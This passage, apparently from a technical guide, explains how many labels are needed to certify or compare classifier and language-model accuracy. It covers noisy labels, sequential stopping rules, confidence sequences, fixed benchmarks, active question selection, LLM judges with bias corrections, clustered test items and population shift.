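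In this model, there are two categories, each annotator is right with probability q, which is above one half, and the evaluator picks the classifier that agrees with more of the final labels. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers. If the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the classifiers' mistakes, the measured gap averages (2q − 1)Δ, where Δ is the true gap. With q = 0.8 this is 0.6Δ. A majority of three such annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the average measured gap to 0.792Δ, or 1.32 times as large. But using the same labels on three times as many examples makes the estimate √3 ≈ 1.73 times as precise. Voting among three annotators increases the measured gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5, so labelling more examples is always better.

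That argument compares two Hoeffding bounds, and one of them might be looser than the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, whose rate is exact. Let x be the probability that an example favours the better classifier, y the probability that it favours the worse one, and z the probability that it favours neither. The chance that the better classifier fails to come out ahead on n examples is at most

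(2√(xy) + z)ⁿ,

and no smaller base would work for every large n.

Suppose one classifier is 85% accurate, its rivals are each 75% accurate, annotators are right 75% of the time, and the classifiers' and annotators' mistakes are all independent. Then x = 0.1875, y = 0.1375 and z = 0.675, and the base is about 0.99613. With one label on each of 1,500 examples, the Cramér bound and the union bound together guarantee with 95% confidence that the best classifier beats 16 rivals. At the same confidence, Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee that it beats one rival with 1,500 labels, and needs about 4,600 labels for 16. With 3,000 labels, the Cramér bound allows about 2,600 times as many rivals as Hoeffding's.

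The theorem assumes that examples and annotators are independent draws. It allows the classifiers' mistakes to be related to each other and to the annotators' mistakes, under two conditions. First, labels must be at least as accurate on the examples that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. Second, differences in difficulty between examples must not make majority voting especially helpful to the better classifier.

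The first condition can fail if the worse classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes, for example by training on part of the test set. Single labels may then favour the worse classifier on average, in which case collecting more of them makes the wrong choice more likely. Majority voting can correct this.

The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for every budget. They checked nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no credible exception. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) found a similar result with real annotators, who chose between the outputs of two systems. Using one worker per item took the least labelling to identify the better system.

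One label per example is a poor choice if unlabelled examples are expensive to collect. It can also be the wrong choice if the owner needs to certify the accuracy itself. In the example above, a classifier that is 85% accurate agrees with single labels only 67.5% of the time, and collecting more single labels doesn't bring that figure closer to 85%.

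## Can labelling stop early, or skip some examples?

Most of the counts so far assume that the owner fixes the number of labels before seeing any results. An owner who pays $10 a label would rather stop as soon as the answer is clear and skip examples that the classifier almost certainly gets right. Both are possible with intervals built for the purpose, but these intervals are wider, and the extra labels needed to narrow them can cancel the savings.

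### Why repeated checking breaks an interval

Suppose the owner labels 1,000 examples, computes a 95% interval, then labels 1,000 more and computes another interval from all 2,000. Each interval misses the true accuracy about 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one misses is about 8.3%. That chance rises to about 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten, and 25% with twenty. An owner who stops at whichever check gives the result they like best can therefore report a wrong interval far more often than the stated 5%.

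In *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues simulated this for Hoeffding's inequality, using 1,000 sequences of fair coin tosses. After every toss, they checked each sequence against the one-sided Hoeffding limit for a 5% failure probability. About a quarter of the sequences crossed the limit before 100,000 tosses. The paper also proves that any margin shrinking in proportion to 1/√n eventually fails, so someone who labels for long enough is certain to see a Hoeffding interval that excludes the true value.

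Stopping when the interval is narrow enough does less harm. Suppose the owner of the 95%-accurate classifier recomputes the normal interval after every label from the 500th onwards, and stops when its half-width reaches one point. If the measured accuracy is too high by luck, the measured variance is smaller and labelling ends sooner. The owner stops at about 1,475 labels if the measured accuracy is 96%, and at about 2,170 if it is 94%. The final interval misses the true accuracy roughly 6% to 7% of the time, and most of those misses are too high. Checking from the 30th label would be much worse. The classifier gets the first 30 examples right with probability 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%, and the normal interval is then 100% ± 0, so the owner stops immediately.

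### Planned checks

The union bound that covers several models also covers several checks of one model. The owner fixes the checks in advance and divides δ among them. For example, four checks can each use a Clopper–Pearson interval with a failure probability of 1.25%. The owner stops at the first check where the interval lies within one point of the measured accuracy:

| Labels | Lowest score at which labelling stops |
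|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 98% |
| 4,000 | about 94% |
| 8,000 | about 86% |
| 16,000 | any score |

With probability at least 95%, all four intervals contain the true accuracy, so the one the owner reports is valid whichever check ends the labelling. For a 95%-accurate classifier, labelling stops at 4,000 labels more than 99% of the time. The two-stage pilot takes 6,247, and an owner who correctly guesses the accuracy in advance needs about 2,200. The design guarantees a margin of one point for every classifier and never takes more than 16,000 labels, which is below Hoeffding's 18,445. Each interval is about 27% wider than an ordinary 95% interval from the same labels, so reaching a given width takes about 62% more labels.

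Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, check after every label instead. They give the check after label t a failure probability d_t, such as δ/(11t^1.1), which becomes small quickly enough that the total never exceeds δ. The margin at that check comes from an empirical Bernstein bound:

√(2V ln(3/d_t)/t) + 3 ln(3/d_t)/t,

where V is the measured variance. Their rule, called EBStop, has a relative tolerance, so it estimates a mean to within a chosen share of its true value. It keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit so far, and stops when 1 + ε times the first is at least 1 − ε times the second.

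For a classifier with a 5% error rate, a relative tolerance of 20% is one percentage point. With δ = 0.05, EBStop needs about 26,000 labels to reach that tolerance, more than Hoeffding's inequality needs with no checks along the way. A refinement divides labelling into periods, each about 10% longer than the last, and gives each period one share of δ. Splitting δ among about 100 periods instead of 26,000 separate checks reduces the number of labels to about 19,000.

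EBStop does better against rules that check after every label but ignore the variance. Mnih and colleagues found that, for right-or-wrong data with a low mean μ, it needs fewer samples by a factor of roughly 1/μ. In their simulations with ε = δ = 0.1, no rule returned an estimate outside its tolerance, which suggests that all of them take more samples than they need.

### Intervals that hold at every moment

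A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true accuracy. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives an equivalent definition, in which the interval at the moment of stopping contains the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, however the evaluator uses the data so far to decide when to stop. Such intervals are called anytime-valid. The margins of Mnih and colleagues give a confidence sequence, and *Near Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* credits them with showing that any confidence sequence can be used to decide when to stop.

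Zhao and colleagues give an anytime-valid version of Hoeffding's inequality that needs only a calculator. With a failure probability of δ/2 on each side, its half-width after n labels is

√((0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + b)/n), where b = ln(24/δ)/1.8.

In the running example b is 3.43, and the half-width falls to one percentage point at about 62,900 labels, 3.4 times Hoeffding's count. The width doesn't depend on the results, so waiting for the interval to narrow can't save labels. The interval is useful only for questions that the results can settle early, such as whether the accuracy is above a threshold.

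Better constructions need fewer labels. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) reports a confidence sequence at most twice as wide as the ordinary normal interval over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. Matching that interval's precision could therefore still take up to four times as many labels.

Ville's inequality keeps the betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas valid no matter when labelling stops. They can also settle whether accuracy exceeds a threshold with few labels. Suppose the owner wants to show that a classifier is more than 90% accurate and expects it to be 95% accurate. The gambler again starts with one unit, multiplies the capital by 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.056 after each right answer and halves it after each wrong one. The owner can stop and make the claim once the capital reaches 20 units. If the accuracy is exactly 90%, the multiplier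 averages 1, so the capital reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however long labelling goes on. Reaching 20 takes about 180 labels on average if the accuracy is 95%, and about 65 if it is 99%. The minimum is 56, when every answer is right. A fixed-size test with the same 5% risk of a false claim needs 240 labels to give the 95%-accurate classifier a 90% chance of passing.

The bet suits only classifiers much better than the threshold. For a 92%-accurate classifier, the capital shrinks over time, and the owner will probably never prove that accuracy exceeds 90%. Adjusting the bets as results arrive avoids this, but the 95%-accurate classifier then needs more labels. The accuracy measured when labelling stops also tends to be too high, because a run of right answers triggers the stop. The owner should instead report the interval or the claim that accuracy exceeds 90%.

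*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) offers a Bayesian alternative. Under the Stopping Rule Principle, the probabilities that a Bayesian analysis assigns to each accuracy depend on the prior and the data but not on why labelling stopped. An evaluator can therefore stop once a range containing 95% of the probability is narrow enough. The 95% guarantee holds on average over the prior, so coverage can be lower for a particular accuracy. The method also requires the questions to come in random order, and it can fail if the evaluator chooses questions adaptively or the model changes during the test.

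### When the target is a fixed list of questions

Sometimes the owner only wants the score that a model would get on a particular list of N questions, such as a published benchmark. Labelling all N answers then gives the score exactly. Labelling a random n of them without repeats leaves only the other N − n uncertain, which reduces the variance of the measured accuracy to

(p(1 − p)/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

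If n₀ labels are enough for an unlimited population, setting this variance equal to p(1 − p)/n₀ and solving for n gives

n = n₀/(1 + (n₀ − 1)/N).

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the normal approximation near 50% accuracy gives n₀ = 9,604 labelled examples. With a list of 12,000 questions, the count falls to 9,604/1.80025 ≈ 5,335.

| Questions on the list | Labels, accuracy near 50% | Labels, accuracy 95% |
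|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 906 | 646 |
| 12,000 | 5,335 | 1,584 |
| 100,000 | 8,763 | 1,792 |
| Unlimited | 9,604 | 1,825 |

High accuracy and a short list both reduce the number of labels needed, but their savings partly overlap. At 95% accuracy, the 1,825 labels needed without a fixed list are a small part of the 12,000 questions, so fixing the list saves only 13%. The owner also gives up any claim about new questions.

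The number of labels needed can also be computed exactly for a finite list. *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimating Proportion of Finite Population* (Chen, 2007) replaces the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric, which describes draws without repeats. As in the binomial case, n + 2 checks are enough for a sample of n, however long the list is.

Hoeffding's inequality remains valid when examples are drawn without replacement. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the expected value of any convex function of the total, such as the exponential in the inequality's proof, is no larger without replacement than with it, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* notes. But the formula doesn't depend on the size of the list, so it requires 18,445 labels even from a list of 12,000. Later bounds account for the list's size, and *Confidence Sequences for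 Sampling Without Replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives intervals that remain valid whenever labelling stops.

### Predictions for the questions without labels

If someone can predict which questions the model will get right, labels need only correct the predictions. Let m_j be the predicted chance that the model answers question j correctly, and let z_j be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator averages the predictions over all N questions, then adds a correction from the labelled ones:

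estimate = average of m_j over all N + average of (z_j − m_j)/(N·q_j) over the labelled ones,

where q_j is the chance of choosing question j at each draw. The weight 1/(N·q_j) is 1 if all questions are equally likely. If the evaluator chooses some questions more often, it reduces their influence to compensate. The correction removes any bias in the predictions, so bad predictions make the estimate noisier without making it wrong on average.

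Suppose a model is right on 95% of a very long list, and an earlier test shows that a tenth of the questions are hard. The model gets 60% of these right and 98.9% of the others. Without predictions, the variance per label is 0.0475. Using 0.6 and 0.989 as predictions lowers it to

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.989 × 0.011 ≈ 0.034.

By the normal approximation, the number of labels needed for a one-point margin falls from 1,825 to about 1,300. The evaluator can reduce this further by choosing each question with probability proportional to √(m_j(1 − m_j)), which puts 34% of the labels on the hard tenth. The variance is then the square of the average of √(m_j(1 − m_j)), or 0.0205, and about 790 labels are needed.

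A model's stated confidence can also separate easy questions from hard ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, by the confidence that models reported in their answers. The models were often overconfident, but grouping can still help as long as accuracy differs between groups. For GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54% of the questions correctly, 200 labels spread in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 points. An ordinary random sample of 200 would give about 2.76, so grouping achieves the same precision with about a fifth fewer labels. Labelling the same number from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the questions were in a few large groups.

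None of this saving appears in the guarantee that Choi and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality. If π_j is the share of questions in group j and n_j is the number of labels it gets, the chance of an error of at least ε is at most

2·exp(−2ε²/Σ(π_j²/n_j)).

Proportional allocation makes the sum as small as possible, and it then equals 1/n, which gives the ordinary Hoeffding bound for n labels.

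### Factorized Active Querying

Factorized Active Querying, the question-selection method of Wu and colleagues, predicts which questions a new model will answer correctly from a table of earlier models' results. It represents each model and each question as a short list of numbers, and predicts whether the model answers correctly from how well the two lists match. A new model's numbers start at the average of the earlier models' and are updated after each answer. At first the method mainly chooses questions whose answers are most informative about the new model, and later it chooses those whose answers are hardest to predict. A small part of the selection probability is spread evenly over all questions, so any of them could be chosen.

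The method was tested on 2,200 newer models, using results from 2,200 older ones. On the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, 1,500 queries gave a confidence interval as narrow as uniform sampling gave with 7,515. Across both question sets, the gain over uniform sampling was four- to fivefold, and coverage stayed within one percentage point of 95%.

The uniform baseline is weak, however. It selects each question independently at random, then divides the number of right answers by the planned number of queries. Because the number of questions asked varies, the variance of the accuracy estimate is nearly proportional to p instead of p(1 − p). For a model that is right 40% of the time, that is about 1.7 times the variance from an ordinary random sample. The 1.8- to 2.4-fold gain over the strongest alternative is a better guide to what an evaluator would save.

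The gain also depends on the historical table. When the benchmark had no earlier results, the method used information from similar questions on another benchmark, and its gain over uniform sampling was at most 1.32-fold. Wu and colleagues state that without history or other useful predictions, the method can't beat uniform sampling.

The 95% coverage is a large-sample result, and the guaranteed interval, with its half-width of 1.57 at 1,200 queries, is useless. That interval comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to draws that depend on earlier results, and it is so wide because of the weights. The uniform component guarantees each question only 5% of the probability it would have under uniform sampling, so a weight can be as large as 20. One answer can then shift the correction by anything from −20 to 20, a range of 40, and Hoeffding's formula gives

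40 × √(ln 40/2,400) ≈ 1.57.

Weights this large are rare, but Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built an anytime-valid counterpart from betting and from a related method based on likelihood ratios. They find that the interval narrows more slowly when predictions are inaccurate or selection is very uneven. Uneven selection limits betting because the gambler must never be able to lose more money than they have, so the largest permitted bet shrinks as the largest weight grows. For an accuracy near 95%, this limit is about 0.5 under uniform selection and about 0.05 if weights can reach 20. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was best everywhere, and uniform selection with betting, the simplest option, was competitive in every setting.

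### CELEUS

*CELEUS* (2026) describes a method whose coverage guarantee holds at any sample size and whenever labelling stops. The evaluator first runs the model on a large pool of unlabelled examples. After each new label, the method estimates the pool's error rate from the labels so far, predicted errors for the rest, and a weighted correction from the newest label. It builds its confidence bounds by betting on these estimates. The predictions come from how evenly the model spreads its probability among the possible answers, and a smaller model helps to choose which examples to label. Every remaining example keeps at least 40% of the probability that uniform selection would give it, so no weight exceeds 2.5.

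The experiments used three public datasets and stopped when the 95% interval had a total width of five points, or ±2.5 points.

| Dataset | Examples in the pool | Betting with uniform selection | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

These are median label counts, and the reductions are 54%, 60% and 62%. But for ±2.5 points at 95% confidence, a fixed-size Hoeffding sample needs 2,952 labels, fewer than CELEUS used on any of the three datasets. The exact interval needs about 1,580 even at 50% accuracy. An owner who only wants this margin is therefore better off labelling a fixed random sample. CELEUS saves labels for owners who need to watch the interval and be able to stop at any moment.

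Part of the cost comes from moving from the pool to the population. CELEUS gives half of δ to the betting interval, which covers the accuracy on the pool, and half to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the gap between pool and population. That second part adds

√(ln(2/0.025)/(2N))

to each side of the interval for a pool of N examples. This is 0.57 points for SST-2 and 0.41 for AG News, and further labels from the same pool don't reduce it. For the running example's one-point margin, the pool would need more than 21,910 examples before the betting interval had any room at all. Hoeffding's count returns as a number of examples to run the model on.

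The same experiments tested whether Cer-Eval, the grouping method of Wang and colleagues, achieves its stated coverage when it learns its groups from labels already collected. In a simulation designed to expose any shortfall, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when labelling stopped, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. On MMLU, CELEUS also needed 16% to 37% fewer labels than Cer-Eval.

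### A second model as judge

An evaluator can also ask another language model to judge every answer, and spend human labels only on measuring how often the judge is wrong. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share a of wrong ones, the share it accepts overall is q = sp + a(1 − p), and solving for the accuracy gives

p = (q − a)/(s − a).

Dividing by s − a magnifies errors in the estimates of s, a and q. A judge that accepts every answer would be right about 95% of the answers from a 95%-accurate classifier, but s − a would be zero, so its decisions would be useless for estimating accuracy.

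Choi and colleagues compare the human labels that direct checking needs with those needed to measure the judge, assuming unlimited free judgments. The ratio is

p(1 − p)(s − a)² / [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(a(1 − a))]²,

and the judge saves labels only if it is above 1. For a 95%-accurate classifier and a judge that accepts 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it is 0.90, so using the judge takes about 11% more human labels than checking answers directly. The formula also assumes that the evaluator already has enough known wrong answers to measure a. For this classifier, finding 100 of them would take about 2,000 labels.

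On MMLU-Pro, the ratio exceeded 1 in only six of 56 pairings of a model and a judge. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the ratio was 0.25, so the evaluator would need four times as many human labels as with direct checking. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images to the questions, the ratio never exceeded 1.

### Skipping repeated runs

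Some evaluations run a model several times on each task because its answers vary, and the evaluator may want to skip some of the runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, so the target is the average of 4,400 outcomes. If the five runs of each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact score. But the evaluator can't tell from one run per task whether the runs agree. Cheng and colleagues prove that any valid 95% interval based on one run per task must therefore have an average width of at least about one percentage point for some sets of outcomes in which all runs agree.

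With a budget of 1,100 outputs, the method runs all 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. It then uses the number of disagreements between the two runs to limit the error from the runs it skipped. On LiveCodeBench, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Uniform sampling would need about 1,800 outputs to match that.

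The saving depends on repeated runs of the same task mostly agreeing. If they always agree, repeating a fixed share of the tasks makes the width shrink as 1/M for M tasks, instead of 1/√M with one run per task. Cheng and colleagues prove that no valid method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it chooses each run after seeing the earlier results.

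## What if the examples are related or the labels are wrong?

All the counts so far assume that the evaluator draws test examples independently and that every label is correct. Whichever inequality the evaluator uses, related examples make the interval too narrow, and wrong labels centre it on the wrong number.

### Examples that come in groups

Suppose a test set has n examples in groups of m, such as ten questions about one passage. The groups are independent, but a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between the correctness indicators of two examples in the same group.

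The variance of the number of right answers is the sum of the n separate variances, each p(1 − p), plus the covariances within groups. Each example has m − 1 partners, and its covariance with each of them is ρp(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives

variance of p̂ = (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the last factor the design effect. With groups of 10 and ρ = 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the exact interval in the running example needs about 6,160 labels instead of 2,200. An owner who ignores the grouping and labels 2,200 examples gets the precision of about 790 independent ones. The measured accuracy is then off by more than one percentage point about 20% of the time.

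Larger groups help less and less. With G groups, the variance is

(p(1 − p)/G) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m),

which never falls below ρp(1 − p)/G. At ρ = 0.2, the 95%-accurate classifier needs at least 365 groups for a one-point margin, even with thousands of examples in each.

An evaluator can still get a guarantee by treating each group as a single example. The fraction of correct answers in a group is a score between 0 and 1, and the groups are independent. If the groups are the same size, the average score equals the measured accuracy. With groups of 10, Hoeffding's inequality then requires 18,445 groups, or 184,450 labels. Gaffke's interval uses the spread of the group scores and needs roughly 750 groups, or 7,500 labels.

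### How strong the correlation is in practice

Miller recommends a standard error that needs neither equal groups nor a value for ρ. For each group, the evaluator adds up the differences between the group's scores and the overall average, then squares the total. The evaluator then adds the squares for all groups, takes the square root and divides by n to get the standard error. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. To compare two models, the evaluator does the same with the differences between their scores.

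Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Grouped ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
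| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but measures accuracy more precisely.

Benchmarks with many questions generated from one template can be much worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether language models recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each rule. The correlation within a rule averages 0.896, so the design effect is about 40 and the whole benchmark gives about as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% margin grows from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish between three leading models that score within a point of each other.

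When there are few groups, the estimate of the correlation is unreliable. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulated a classifier whose accuracy averaged 90% but varied from person to person, with a correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals that allowed for the design effect contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time. Also using the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people, raised this to 94.7%.

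The donors of handwriting data to Guyon and colleagues asked for 1,000 characters per writer, which made the test set ten times as large as the theory for independent data required. The formula suggests that the donors would have gained more from extra writers. If the correlation between characters by the same writer is 0.05, then 100 characters from each of 100 writers are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones, and 1,000 from each are equivalent to only about 2,000. But 100,000 characters taken as 100 from each of 1,000 writers are equivalent to about 16,800 independent ones.

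The donors also wanted the training and test data to come from different writers. Otherwise a program can learn the test writers' habits, and its score then overstates how well it reads a stranger's handwriting. This precaution is unnecessary if the program will only read those writers' handwriting.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the spam filter is 95% accurate, but 3% of the test labels are wrong at random. The filter agrees with the label when both are right or, since there are only two categories, when both are wrong. The measured accuracy therefore averages

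0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923.

This is 2.7 points too low at any sample size, and collecting more labels makes the certificate worse. The exact 95% interval is wide enough to contain the true accuracy a little over 60% of the time with 200 labels, but only about 0.1% of the time with 2,200.

If a share r of the labels are wrong at random, the bias is r(2p − 1). For this filter, r has to be below about 1.1% to keep the bias within one point, and a bias of one point would leave no room for sampling error.

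Annotators' mistakes are often not random, because the emails that confuse a filter may also confuse people. A filter that is 95% accurate would score 98% if 3% of the labels were wrong and all of them fell on emails it got wrong. It would score 92% if they all fell on emails it got right. If r is the share of wrong labels, the average score is always within r of the true accuracy, so an owner can include r in the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point and at most 0.5% of labels wrong, half a point is left for sampling error. Bernstein's inequality then requires about 15,800 labels for a classifier that is at least 95% accurate, compared with 3,751 if every label is correct.

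### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows how often the labels are wrong can remove the bias. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is the formula already given for a model that acts as judge:

p = (q − a)/(s − a).

The labels now take the judge's place, so q is the share of all answers labelled right, s is the share of right answers labelled right, and a is the share of wrong answers labelled right. In the spam example, this gives an accuracy of (0.923 − 0.03)/(0.97 − 0.03) = 0.95.

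The correction makes the estimate noisier. The variance per label rises from 0.0475 to 0.923 × 0.077 ≈ 0.071, and dividing by 0.94 increases the error further. By the normal approximation, a one-point margin needs about 3,090 labels instead of 1,825.

Usually nobody knows s and a, so experts have to check some of the labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

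[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/n₀]/(s − a)²,

where n is the number of ordinary labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that experts have checked. More ordinary labels shrink only the first term. With 10,000 ordinary labels, the spam filter's owner needs about 1,830 expert-checked emails for a one-point margin. But experts could measure the accuracy directly with 1,825 emails and no ordinary labels at all.

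Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It starts from the accuracy on the expert-checked examples and adjusts it by

λ × (q on the ordinary sample − q on the checked sample).

If the ordinary labels mark more answers right in the large sample than in the checked one, the checked sample was probably harder than average, and the adjustment raises the estimate. The original method sets λ = 1, and a later version chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the original version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their variance formulas give these counts for the spam filter:

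| Use of 10,000 ordinary labels | Expert-checked emails for ±1 point |
|---|---|
| None | 1,825 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1,830 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1,550 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.58) | 830 |

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of right answers differs between the checked examples and the test set, provided that s and a stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that case, so its checked examples must be a random sample from the population being tested.

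Experts make mistakes too. Choi and colleagues note that if the experts' error rates are unknown, one label per answer is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy, however many answers are checked. Dorner and Hardt showed that noisy single labels can still rank two classifiers. Certifying an accuracy, however, requires repeated labels, expert review of disagreements, or a justified limit on the error rate.

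### Language models as judges

The same formulas apply when a language model grades the answers, but the error rates are often much higher. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above, so a 95%-accurate classifier would score about 87%. In their simulations, the ordinary 95% interval around the judge's score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval, which used 200 human-checked examples, contained it close to 95% of the time.

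This coverage required wider intervals, however. On Chatbot Arena data, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates had average total widths of 18 to 27 points. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on that benchmark, and none gave a smaller variance than human labelling alone for the same number of human labels. One judge did on an easier benchmark.

The condition for a saving is hard to meet when the classifier's accuracy is high. If the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, and its judgments are free and unlimited, it must be correct at least 85.4% of the time to help measure a 50%-accurate classifier, and at least 95.8% of the time for a 95%-accurate one.

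Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of several models. The correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as judge, s − a was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen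 correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model separately by prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

Measuring s − a separately for each model can reveal this problem, but it requires the labels that sharing one set of error rates was meant to save. It can also miss the problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in s − a between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

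### A different population

A certificate covers only the population from which the evaluator drew the examples. Guyon and colleagues describe a competition in which more than 20 programs read handwritten characters. The organisers supplied training samples written by US Census Bureau employees, then tested the programs on samples that high-school students had written on the same kind of form. The students' writing was sloppier, and performance dropped significantly.

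Such a shift can change accuracy by far more than a one-point tolerance. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, so a Hoeffding interval of ±1 point from 18,445 of the original images would have been far from the new accuracy.

Much smaller changes can matter too. Suppose the spam filter is right on 98% of ordinary emails and 68% of emails in a second language, which make up a tenth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 95%. If the second language's share rises to 14%, overall accuracy falls to 93.8%, even though the filter's accuracy on each kind of email is unchanged. An owner who knows the new shares can recalculate the overall accuracy from the accuracy on each kind, but only if the test set included every kind. If 2% of future emails are of a kind missing from the test set, and the filter is 95% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from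 93.1% to 95.1%.
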